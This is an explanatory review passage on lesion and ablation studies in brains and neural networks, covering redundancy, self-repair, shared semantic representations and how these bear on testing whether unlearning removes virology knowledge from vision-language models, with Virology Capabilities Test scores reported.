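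These three studies used models that take only text. A developer who filtered out written accounts of a virus but kept labelled diagrams of it might produce a model that answers questions about the diagrams but does badly on written questions. It would look like a model with a damaged text store or a blocked text route, although nobody had damaged anything. The training history would show whether the written accounts had been filtered out, but outside researchers can't see it for most models in use.

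## Whether a capability that survives damage has a second copy

Karl Lashley ran maze experiments to find where rats stored what they had learned, but he never found it. The amount of cortex a rat lost mattered much more than which part it lost, so each small piece looked dispensable even though the rat needed the cortex as a whole.

A developer faces the same puzzle if a vision-language model still answers questions about a virus after losing some of its parts. There are at least four possible explanations:

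- The missing parts had nothing to do with the virus.
- The model has another copy of the knowledge, or another mechanism that is enough by itself.
- The knowledge is spread so thinly that no small part matters much.
- Other parts behave differently after the damage and make up for some of the loss.

Lashley's results suggest that the rats' knowledge was spread thinly across the cortex, but they could also arise if each area had its own function. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements. If different areas of cortex handle these senses, larger lesions remove more of them and make the rat worse at finding its way.

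### Removing two parts separately and together

Suppose a capability depends on two parts, A and B, and the score is 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. If either part is enough, removing only one leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. If the capability needs both parts, removing either one lowers the score to 0.

Single lesions can distinguish these two arrangements, but they can't distinguish two parts that are each sufficient from two that are irrelevant, because with either pair the score stays at 1 when only one part is lesioned.

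One way to give each part its due is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings fairly among the members. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, applied it to stroke patients. If *v*(*S*) is the score when only the parts in the set *S* are intact, then adding part *i* changes the score by

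Δ<sub>*i*</sub>(*S*) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*).

The Shapley value of part *i* is the average change in the capability from adding that part, taken over every order in which the parts can be added, one at a time, to a system that has none. Two parts, A and B, can be added in two orders. If either part is enough for the capability, A adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its value is 0.5. If the capability needs both, A adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its value is again 0.5.

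A different calculation separates the two cases. The interaction between A and B is

*I* = *v*(A, B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(neither).

This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either part alone is enough for the capability, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 if it needs both. The table adds two more arrangements.

| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Shapley value of each part | Interaction |
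|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| The capability needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Each part supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither part matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) shows where the −1 comes from with a toy network. Its output is *a* + *b* − *ab*, which equals 1 if either or both inputs are 1. The product term is the overlap between the two inputs. When both inputs are 1, removing one at a time subtracts the overlap twice, so the two losses add up to 0. Keeping one at a time never subtracts it, so the two scores add up to 2. The Shapley value splits the overlap evenly between the inputs, so its two values add up to the true output of 1.

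A negative interaction shows that two parts can compensate for each other's loss, but it doesn't prove that each has a full copy. Suppose 100 pieces of cortex each hold 1% of what a rat knows about a maze, and the rat fails if it has less than 85% left. Removing either of two separate groups of ten pieces would not make it fail, but removing both groups would. The interaction between the groups is −1, although neither could guide the rat by itself. To test whether one group has a full copy, an experimenter would remove the other 90 pieces and see whether the rat can still run the maze. This test is hard to do in a language model because a model needs a lot of general machinery to produce any answer at all.

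### Self-repair in language models

Removing part of a language model often hurts performance less than the part's normal contribution would suggest. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a model with 7 billion weights and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's preferred next word. Then they replaced that output with the layer's output on another prompt, let the later layers recompute, and measured how far the score fell.

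Ablating a layer should lower the preferred word's score by at least the layer's direct contribution, because later layers also lose information that they might have used. For most layers, the score fell by less than that. In one example, after the researchers ablated the attention step in layer 18, the attention step in layer 20 contributed more. Some later layers that normally lower the preferred word's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss.

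This model's developers trained it without dropout, which had earlier been suggested as the reason models learn to compensate for damage. Dropout switches off units at random during training, so a network trained with it benefits from having spares. McGrath and colleagues warn that a part may be important even if removing it has little effect. The losses Han and colleagues measured after their ablations may therefore understate what the missing neurons normally do.

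Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at smaller lesions. An attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel, and they ablated one head at a time in models from several families. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the score of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so that the model did better without the head.

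Perhaps 30% of this repair needs no other part to take over. Before a model calculates its final scores, it divides its activity by a measure of the activity's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. If the divisor is *S* before the lesion and *S*′ after it, and nothing else responds, then

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE.

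For instance, suppose a correct token has a score of 15, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This is less than half the expected loss of 0.5, even though no other head has changed its output.

### Backups and counterweights

The best-documented backup is in GPT-2 small, for sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three heads that normally copy the right name to the output. Removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads along with those eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The paper calculates interactions from damage instead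 of scores, so redundancy has a positive sign there.

Gong and colleagues also prove that no measurement of single parts in an undamaged model can reliably find a backup. Their proof constructs two parts that have the same activity, the same influence on the output, and no effect when removed individually. Only one of them becomes important after the main part is gone. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head under two conditions, first in the intact model and then after removing the three main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows.

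The ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing a different set of three heads before the ranking did similar damage, but the score fell to about 0.40. The backups thus respond to the loss of the heads removed originally, not to damage in general.

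Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything switches on after a lesion. They argue that some parts always push against an answer in proportion to how strongly another part pushes for it. Removing the other part also removes this opposition, so the answer survives better than expected.

To test this, they changed the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it. Four models judged whether statements were true, and in each model one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. If λ is the strength of their signal, with 1 for normal, 0 for none and −1 for reversed, then the contribution of a later unit roughly followed a straight line:

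*E*(λ) = own + γλ.

"Own" is what the unit contributes without the signal, and γ is a fixed number, negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after a serious loss would have stayed flat at first and then risen.

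A counterweight can still look like a dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' test. Suppose "own" is 0.4 and γ is −0.4. In the intact model, the unit contributes nothing, so removing it has no effect. Without the main signal, it contributes 0.4, so removing it weakens the answer. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, but it must get part of the answer from somewhere other than the main signal, so it is something like a second source. If "own" were 0, the unit would stop opposing the answer when the main signal was removed, but this response would not be evidence of a second source.

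Parts of undamaged models often oppose each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, and reverses more when that layer added more. Ablating one layer should therefore make the next one reverse less, which would automatically restore some of the loss. But this pattern can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, which is one of the two families without it.

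Ahmad and colleagues' own explanation may be more accurate, since seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test on the same kind of sentence behaved as counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in another model, Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten information-retrieving heads one after another, the backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying almost stopped suppressing it.

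These results provide little evidence about whether a model stores facts more than once. In the sentence about Mary and John, the answer is in the prompt, so the model only has to copy it. The eight extra heads are a second mechanism for copying a name, and a model could have several such mechanisms but store only one record of where a singer was born.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

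If a model stored each fact in one place, editing that place should be the best way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had learned. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing. For example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city where the Space Needle is. Adding random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" cut this to 0.001. They then restored the normal activity in a few layers at a time to see how much of the probability came back.

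They next edited the weights of a single layer to make the model give a false answer, and repeated this at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Knowing where a fact seemed to be therefore barely helped in choosing where to edit it.

The contrast between those two figures is less striking than it looks. The edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, including making the true answer less likely, which is closer to what a developer wants from unlearning. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

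Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some of them happen to. An edit in one layer might then override information that other layers have added. On this view, a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer or that the original fact is gone, and a relearning test might still recover it. Causal tracing can't settle where the fact is stored either, because it finds the layers whose activity carries the fact as the model runs, and a layer can pass on a fact that an earlier layer's weights supplied.

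### When a second lesion repairs the first

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found another way for a capability to survive damage. They trained a 19-unit network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. They then lesioned its units and connections, first one at a time and then in many combinations, to estimate Shapley values.

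Removing unit 0, with all 11 of its connections, did no harm, but cutting only the unit's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network. The harmless removal therefore isn't enough to show that the unit was irrelevant or had a backup.

Unit 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Another unit excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Removing the self-connection makes unit 0 override the other actions, so the player freezes. Removing the exciting input as well keeps unit 0 inactive, and the network plays normally again. This resembles the Sprague effect in neurology, in which a second brain lesion partly reverses the harm done by the first.

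In an idealised version, the network scores 0 if it loses only the self-connection, and 1 if it loses only the input connection, both connections or neither. The self-connection has a Shapley value of 0.5 and the input connection has −0.5. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = +1, the same as for two parts that the capability needs together, even though the network still scores 1 when it loses both. An interaction therefore has to be interpreted alongside the scores used to calculate it. The signs in this example match Fakhar and Hilgetag's measurements, which include a strongly positive interaction between these two connections.

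### Tolerance of large lesions and collapse after small ones

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, lesioned many sites together in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 256 experts. They estimated each expert's Shapley value for arithmetic, then removed experts and tested the model on school mathematics problems, about 65% of which it normally got right. Removing the 70 least useful experts lowered accuracy by only 14%. Removing a single top expert did about as much damage, and removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero.

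Dixit and colleagues suggest that the less useful experts may be redundant, but most of them may have little to do with mathematics. Their low Shapley values can't be used to distinguish these explanations. If any one of *k* interchangeable copies is enough for a task, each copy has a value of 1/*k*. One of 50 copies would therefore have a value of 0.02, the same as a unique part that supplied 2% of the score.

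*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same contrast between robustness and fragility. Its evidence for wide redundancy comes from earlier work, which found that models can lose most of their attention heads with little effect, but that damage to a handful of neurons can reduce a model to repetitive noise. Its own experiments looked for specific failures. The researchers searched 11 language models for sets of heads whose removal would make a model tell the story of Cinderella, or explain how to make a sandwich, the way someone with aphasia would. Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage. A classifier trained largely on patients' speech judged the answers.

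The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia. After losing 101 heads, Llama-2-13B-chat could no longer tell the story coherently but still answered that it knew the story. The heads in a lesion depended on one another. Restoring a single head's normal activity usually ended the resemblance to aphasia, but about 80% of the resulting answers were machine-like gibberish and 13% resembled healthy speech.

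Some lesions imitated Broca's aphasia, with its broken sentences, and others imitated Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. The two kinds of lesion shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads, so they don't show a double dissociation. The imitated type of aphasia also appeared in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. The lesions damaged language broadly, and the specific symptoms were largely limited to the answer that the search had been trying to change.

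A model can survive random lesions but not targeted ones, so a capability that survives random lesions may have no spare copy. If a model has 1,000 heads and a task depends on 10 of them, a lesion to one random head will miss all 10 in 99% of cases, whereas a search guided by the model's answers may find them.

### The number of lesions needed

A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts and 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible combinations of intact and damaged parts.

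| System | Parts | Pairs | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain regions in the stroke study, on one side | 8 | 28 | 256 |
| Attention heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | About 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> |
| Experts in Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 32,640 | About 10<sup>77</sup> |

Zavaglia and colleagues argue that determining what each region contributes strictly requires a full set of combinations. Even with only eight regions on each side of the brain, they had far too few patients for that: 77 in the left-damage group and 72 in the right-damage group, with one undamaged patient counted in both. They trained a statistical model on these cases to predict the missing scores, so their Shapley values depend partly on those predictions.

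Researchers can also estimate Shapley values from a random sample of lesion orders, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did with 1,000. This works for an average, but a sample can easily miss the one combination of lesions that would expose a backup.

Testing every pair of parts can still miss extra copies. If a model has three copies of a fact, removing any two leaves the third, so every pair has an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 and looks irrelevant. Only removing all three reveals the copies, and GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three heads. There are far more sets of three neurons or single weights.

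Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work by starting from parts they already know to be important. They need two reference measurements of the model's output and two for each of the other 141 heads, or 284 in all. But they remove the candidates one at a time. If the main heads had two complete backups, removing either one would leave the other in place, so both could look irrelevant. Experiments like these can show that particular parts compensate for each other, but they can hardly rule out a further copy elsewhere in a large model.

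The same design would work for asking a language model about a picture, though none of these studies did that. In the invented scores below, A and B are two sets of weights that an experimenter suspects hold the same facts about a virus. The control questions are about other organisms.

| Weights removed | Text questions | Image questions | Control questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
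| A | 88% | 87% | 90% |
| B | 89% | 86% | 89% |
| A and B | 20% | 25% | 88% |

The interaction is 90 − 88 − 89 + 20 = −67 points for text questions, −58 for image questions and −1 for the controls. Either set alone is nearly enough to answer both forms of question, and the double lesion has not damaged the model in general. The experimenter should then remove other pairs of sets of the same size. If this produces the same losses, the knowledge is probably spread thinly, as it may have been in Lashley's rats, rather than concentrated in A and B. If only removing A and B produces them, A and B are good candidates for redundant stores, or for redundant routes to one store, that serve both text and images. If the double lesion had abolished only the text answers, A and B would be redundant for text alone, and the experimenter would have to look elsewhere for what supports the image answers.

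## What removing a modality can show

An experimenter can take away one kind of input, rather than damage a model's weights, and see what the model can still do. The three ways to take away images resemble wearing a blindfold, going blind as an adult and being blind from birth. A blindfold blocks only the view. An adult who goes blind keeps what they learned by sight. A person born blind never learned anything by sight, and their brain developed without it.

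### Withholding, detaching and never having images

The mildest operation withholds the image at test time and leaves the weights unchanged. The experimenter can omit the image, replace it with a blank or noise, or shuffle the images so that each question comes with a picture from another question. A model that gets no picture may reply that it can't see one. A blank avoids that but is an unusual input. A shuffled picture looks normal but contains the wrong information, so a lower score may reflect interference from the wrong picture as well as the loss of the right one. The choice can change the result. Even before Li and colleagues edited their model, it revealed facts about a person more often when shown a different picture than when shown a blank.

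If the model's score holds up when the pictures are removed, it didn't need them to answer the questions, often because it could guess the answers from the wording. Yash Goyal and colleagues found in 2017 that in a popular set of questions about photographs, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". If the score falls, the picture supplied something the model needed, but this doesn't reveal where the model stores the fact. Even a model that knows where someone was born can't say where "the person in this picture" was born without the picture. To test for the fact itself, the experimenter has to supply the person's name instead.

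Detaching the image encoder and the connector is more drastic, but the experimenter may learn even less from it. In most vision-language models, a question without a picture never passes through the encoder, so removing the encoder can't change the answer, however knowledge is organized in the model. An unchanged score on text-only questions shows only that the language model contains enough knowledge to answer them.

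A better use of the detached language model is to compare it with the one its developers started from. As Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, the developers of Qwen2-VL began with a finished text-only model and then trained it on images, whereas the language model in Gemma 3 learned from images during its original training. For a model like Qwen2-VL, any difference in how the detached and original language models answer written questions comes from the later training. To attribute that difference to the images, the experimenter would also need a copy that had the same later training without them.

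The third operation is to train a model without images. If it does as well on written questions as a model trained on the same text plus images, text is enough to learn the capability. If it does worse, the other model may have learned something from the images that it didn't learn from the text, or it may simply have seen more material on the subject.

| Operation | What it leaves intact | What follows if written answers survive |
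|---|---|---|
| Withholding the image | All the weights | The question doesn't need the image |
| Detaching the encoder | The language model, including anything it learned from images | The language model can answer without the encoder |
| Training without images | Nothing learned from images | Text is enough to learn the capability |

If a model still answers written questions without images, that doesn't show that its knowledge is amodal. A model would do this whether it had one store for both modalities or a separate store for text, so the result doesn't favor either arrangement.

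A missing component can be more informative if it leads to a prediction about particular errors. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested such a prediction in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, using LLaVA 1.6, which can name pictures but has no stage that assembles a word from speech sounds. They added noise to the model's weights, collected about 37 million attempts to name 175 pictures, and compared the errors with those of 88 people with aphasia. They predicted that errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", would occur on the same pictures in the model and the patients, but that errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat", would not.

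Correlations were between 0.32 and 0.50 for six of the eight kinds of response, but only 0.11 for real words that sound like the right one and 0.08 for invented words unrelated to it. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that people choose a word and assemble its sounds in separate stages. The gap between the two groups is fairly small, since with 175 pictures the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.11 runs from about −0.04 to 0.25. Invented words that sound like the right one were among the six, although the researchers had made no firm prediction about them. The inference also assumes that nothing else in LLaVA substitutes, even partly, for what is missing, which may not hold because English spelling largely follows sound.

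### Semantic dementia and the hub

Psychologists have long disputed whether human concepts belong to particular senses or to a system that all the senses share. In 2007, Karalyn Patterson, Peter Nestor and Timothy Rogers argued for a shared system, a "hub" at the front of the temporal lobes. On their account, the hub combines information from "spokes" for sight, hearing and the other senses.

The main evidence in *A single-system account of semantic and lexical deficits* (Dilkina, McClelland and Plaut, 2008) comes from semantic dementia, a disease that destroys knowledge of meanings. Patients struggle to name pictures and smells, recognise objects by touch, and match sounds to pictures. They may call a tiger a lion, or choose a bed when asked for a hammock. Yet they largely keep their memory for recent events, their grammar and their ability to reason about shapes and space, so a general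 decline can't explain the losses.

Like other associations, this one across modalities doesn't prove that there is a single store, because the disease shrinks a large area of the brain and could be destroying several neighbouring stores at once. But patients also tend to fail on the same items in different tasks, which one damaged store would explain easily. Separate stores could produce the same pattern if each lost unfamiliar items first, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well researchers control for familiarity.

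A few patients can read aloud words they no longer understand, which seems to be evidence against a single system. One of them, EM, named 34% of pictures correctly but read 98% of words. Dilkina and colleagues knew of only six such patients, whereas a single study included 48 whose reading was impaired. Another patient, WLP, also read 98% of words at first, but 85% after six months and 77% four months later.

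Dilkina and colleagues built a network to see whether one system could reproduce both kinds of patient. Information about an object's appearance, its use, and the spelling and sound of its name met in a single layer, and a direct path also ran from spelling to sound. The researchers varied the amount of reading practice, the size of the direct path, and the location of the damage. With suitable settings, the network matched all five patients they studied, whether or not the patient's reading had declined along with their knowledge. Practice is a plausible factor in EM's case, since EM had worked as a secretary.

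Several different settings fitted the patients' data, so the simulations show that a single system can explain the data but not that people have one. They also suggest a risk in testing AI models. EM could read a word without using its meaning, and a vision-language model might similarly answer a written question from a familiar sequence of words. Damage to a store that normally serves both text and pictures could then impair the model's answers about pictures more than its answers to written questions.

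### Whether intact concepts are amodal

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou accepts that people form abstract concepts but denies that they use amodal symbols. In *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, Barsalou (2016) describes these symbols as arbitrarily related to what they stand for, as the word "dog" doesn't resemble a dog, and able to support basic thinking without the senses. The philosopher Edouard Machery and the neuroscientist Bradford Mahon, among others, defend theories that include amodal symbols. Mahon compares the mind to a car with a clutch, because thought can run without engaging the body or the senses.

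On Barsalou's view, a concept can survive the loss of a sense without being an amodal symbol. A concept of a dog draws on sight, sound, touch, language and feelings, so someone who goes blind still has most of it. This shows that sight isn't necessary for the concept, but what remains could still depend on the other senses.

The hub also doesn't settle the debate about the form of human knowledge. Barsalou proposes that the brain compresses information from several senses into more abstract forms, and damage to this compressed record would affect every modality, as semantic dementia does. A vision-language model can likewise have one store for words and pictures without having the kind of symbols Barsalou rejects. A developer who wants to remove knowledge from a model mainly needs to know how many places it is stored in, rather than its form.

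Evidence from brain activity has also been hard to interpret. When people think about the colour of a banana, areas along the brain's colour vision pathway become active. Barsalou takes this as a sign that concepts reuse the brain's perceptual systems. Supporters of the opposing theory can reply that these areas contain amodal symbols for colour that happen to lie near the visual ones. Unless they also specify where amodal symbols can't be, such activity can hardly count against their theory.

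### When losing visual features looks like losing animals

Removing one kind of information can also look like removing knowledge of a subject. Some patients lose their knowledge of living things and keep most of what they knew about objects. Warrington and Shallice's patient JBR identified 90% of pictures of objects but only 6% of pictures of living things. They suggested that people tell animals apart mainly by how they look, and tools mainly by what they are for. Losing knowledge of how things look could then produce this pattern even if the brain has no separate store for living things.

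In 1991, Martha Farah and James McClelland tested this idea with a neural network. They asked people to mark the visual and functional descriptions in dictionary definitions. Visual descriptions outnumbered functional ones by 7.7 to 1 for living things and by 1.4 to 1 for nonliving things. They built a network with 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meaning (60 visual and 20 functional). They trained it on ten living and ten nonliving things, with visual and functional features in the same proportions as in the definitions. Living things had an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional features, and nonliving things had 9.4 and 6.7.

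Destroying visual units made the network much worse at matching names and pictures of living things, with a smaller effect on nonliving things. Destroying functional units impaired matching mildly, and more for nonliving things than for living ones. No part of the network was dedicated to living things, so the double dissociation between categories came from the division between visual and functional features.

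| Features destroyed | Features left, living things | Features left, nonliving things |
|---|---|---|
| All visual | 12% | 42% |
| All functional | 88% | 58% |

After damage to its visual units, the network also had trouble retrieving the functional features of living things, even though the units for those features were unharmed. The units in a pattern help activate one another, and an animal's two functional features couldn't become active without the sixteen visual ones. This answers an objection to the idea, which is that patients like JBR also forget facts about animals that have nothing to do with appearance, and a loss of visual features alone shouldn't cause that.

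The weakest part of the model is the dictionary count. When Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton repeated it in 1998 with a broader definition of nonvisual features, including facts such as where an animal lives, most of the difference between living and nonliving things disappeared. If their count is closer to what people know, damage to visual features would be far less selective. The network still shows that this kind of loss is possible, but whether it explains real patients depends on the actual ratio of visual to nonvisual features.

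The same mistake is possible with a model that never had images. Suppose it does well on written questions about the genetics of viruses and badly on questions about how infected cells look. An experimenter might conclude that the model lacks a store for cell biology, when it actually lacks the visual information those questions need.

### Different circuits for the same task

Researchers can examine whether an AI model uses the same internal parts for words and pictures. Nikankin and colleagues gave three vision-language models, each with between 7 and 12 billion weights, five tasks, each in a text form and an image form. The models counted objects, did sums, named the colour of an object at a given position, recalled facts about people and landmarks, and judged the mood of a scene. For the sums, the model saw "56 + 14" either as typed text or as a picture of the same characters.

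The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each form of the task almost as well as the whole model. They divided every circuit into three parts. The data part processes the picture or the text that replaces it, the query part processes the question, and the generation part produces the answer at the last token. To measure how far a text circuit and an image circuit overlap, they calculated

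overlap = (*J* − *J*<sub>random</sub>) / (1 − *J*<sub>random</sub>),

where *J* is the number of components the circuits share divided by the number in either, and *J*<sub>random</sub> is the same figure for random circuits of the same sizes. An overlap of 0 is what chance would give, and 1 means that the circuits are identical.

| Part of the circuit | Overlap between text and image | Effect of swapping the part between circuits |
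|---|---|---|
| Data | About 0 | As bad as using random components |
| Query | 0.12 | Small |
| Generation | 0.38 | Small |

On average, the text and image circuits shared 18% of their components, but parts with little overlap can still do the same job. When Nikankin and colleagues swapped the query parts of the two circuits, each circuit still worked nearly as well, which they call a form of redundancy. Only the data parts weren't interchangeable, which makes sense because one processes words and the other processes an image.

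Overlaps as small as 18% seem to be normal for circuits found in this way. Hanna and colleagues found overlaps of 0.11 to 0.15 between circuits for different language tasks, all of them in text. The difference in size between the circuits also limits the score. The text circuits contained about 7% of a model's components and the image circuits about 15%, so even if a text circuit lay entirely inside an image circuit, *J* would be only about 7/15, or 0.47. It would help to measure the overlap between circuits for two differently worded text versions of the same task. If that were also around 18%, the low overlap between text and images would have little to do with modality.

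The experiment keeps one circuit and disables everything else, which tests whether that circuit is enough for the task. This isn't a double dissociation either, because that would require the researchers to disable the text circuit, keep the rest of the model and ask image questions, and then do the reverse. Since the query parts are interchangeable, the model might still work with either one disabled.

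When a model is asked where a singer was born, the data part of each circuit may only recognise the singer. Text and images would then have separate routes to the fact, which could still be stored in one place. But language models often begin to retrieve facts about a subject while still processing its name. In that case, the data part of the text circuit may include some of where the fact is stored, and dividing circuits by position can't separate recognition from recall.

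### A shared space for meaning

Other evidence from inside models seems to point towards a hub. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, borrowed the idea from Patterson and colleagues and suggested that language models represent inputs with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever form they arrive in. If *M*(*x*) is the model's internal activity for an image *x*, *y* is its caption and *u* is an unrelated caption, the hypothesis predicts that

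sim(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) > sim(*M*(*x*), *M*(*u*)),

where sim is cosine similarity. Comparing the caption with an unrelated one is important because all of a model's activity may look somewhat alike.

Wu and colleagues gave two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon, 1,000 photographs and their captions. Each model's internal activity was more similar for matching pairs than for mismatched ones, although neither model's training had directly rewarded this similarity. They also showed LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images and checked which word in its vocabulary was closest to its activity for each patch. In some middle layers, the closest word was the name of the colour for more than 20% of patches, far more than chance would produce with a vocabulary of about 32,000 entries.

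Similar activity might be a by-product that the model never uses, so Wu and colleagues also altered it. They gave Chameleon pictures with two colours and changed the activity for one of them, using a pattern derived from the words for that colour and a new one. Then they asked which two colours the picture contained. If the change had only made the model more likely to output the new word, the new colour could have replaced either of the original two in the answer. They report that such interventions reliably changed the models' answers in the intended way, so the models seem to use the shared space.

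Nikankin and colleagues also found that image activity came to resemble the activity for matching text, but mostly in later layers. By then, the model has already passed much of the picture's information to the question and the answer. They therefore copied the image activity from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model process it again. Accuracy on image questions rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap between images and text. For recalling facts, the gain was only 0.3 to 2.4 points. They chose the best pair of layers for each case, which would produce some gain by chance alone, but the same procedure usually helped text questions less.

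A model can have shared representations and separate circuits. A representation is a pattern of activity, and a circuit is the set of parts that produces or uses it, so two different circuits can produce similar representations. The results are consistent with a model in which separate early parts convert words and pictures into a common form, and later parts, some shared and some only interchangeable, process that form.

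These results still don't show how many times the model stores a fact. The model could use a single store, which takes the common form as input, for both text and image questions. It could also have separate text and image stores that each retrieve the singer's birthplace and output it in the common form. The activity after retrieval would look much the same in either case. Captions and colours are poor tests of this because the answer is already in the picture, so the model doesn't need to recall anything.

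A better experiment would use facts that aren't in the picture. The researchers could find the components that a model needs to recall birthplaces from names, disable them, and then ask where the same people were born, showing photographs instead of giving names. If the model still recognised the faces but could no longer give the birthplaces, it would be more likely that names and photographs rely on a shared store of facts. The researchers would also need to check that the model could still answer other questions about the same photographs, to rule out general damage.

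### The Virology Capabilities Test

The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test measures a potentially hazardous skill that involves both words and pictures. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind it, says the test covers practical laboratory work with viruses, especially working out why an experiment failed. It focuses on methods that could also help someone cause harm but leaves out openly hazardous material. The original version has 322 questions, many with images.

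Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a newer version with 279 questions, 172 of which require an image. Reflection AI tested its model Beam and twelve others on only the 107 that don't. SecureBio has published scores for two OpenAI models on the full test, including the images.

| Test taker | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Text only | 56.4% |
| Beam | Text only | 52% |
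| Human experts | Text only | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All, with images | About 54% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | All, with images | 52.0% |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which also states that the model outscored every expert who had taken the test. These models clearly have much of the practical knowledge that the test measures, but the table can't show whether they need images to use it. Although Beam and GPT-5.5 both scored 52%, they are different models and answered different questions.

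Testing one model on both sets of questions wouldn't be enough either, because the image questions may be harder or cover other topics. The right comparison is between a model's scores on the same image questions with and without the pictures. Neither organisation reports this comparison, and nobody else appears to have published it for this test.

The format suits this comparison because guessing rarely succeeds. Each question in the newer version lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects exactly the correct ones. A random selection is right one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. A model that still scored 30% without the pictures would therefore have to be relying on its knowledge or on clues in the wording.

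All-or-nothing scoring magnifies small differences. Suppose a question has six statements, and a model judges each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all six right 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or 74%, of the time. If a blurred picture lowers its accuracy on each statement to 90%, the score falls to 53%. An experimenter might mistake that drop for the loss of a large part of the model's knowledge.

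Poor visual perception is a more general problem. Nikankin and colleagues point out that vision-language models are considerably less accurate at counting objects in a picture than at counting words in a list, although both tasks require the same skill. Models that miscount objects in a simple picture may well misread a laboratory image too, so a low score on image questions is weak evidence that they lack the relevant knowledge.

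An experimenter could separate a model's ability to interpret pictures from its knowledge by asking a virologist to describe each picture in words. The virologist shouldn't see the statements, because the description might then give away the answer. The following scores are invented.

| What accompanies the question | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 10% |
| The picture | 50% | 47% |
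| The description | 65% | 20% |

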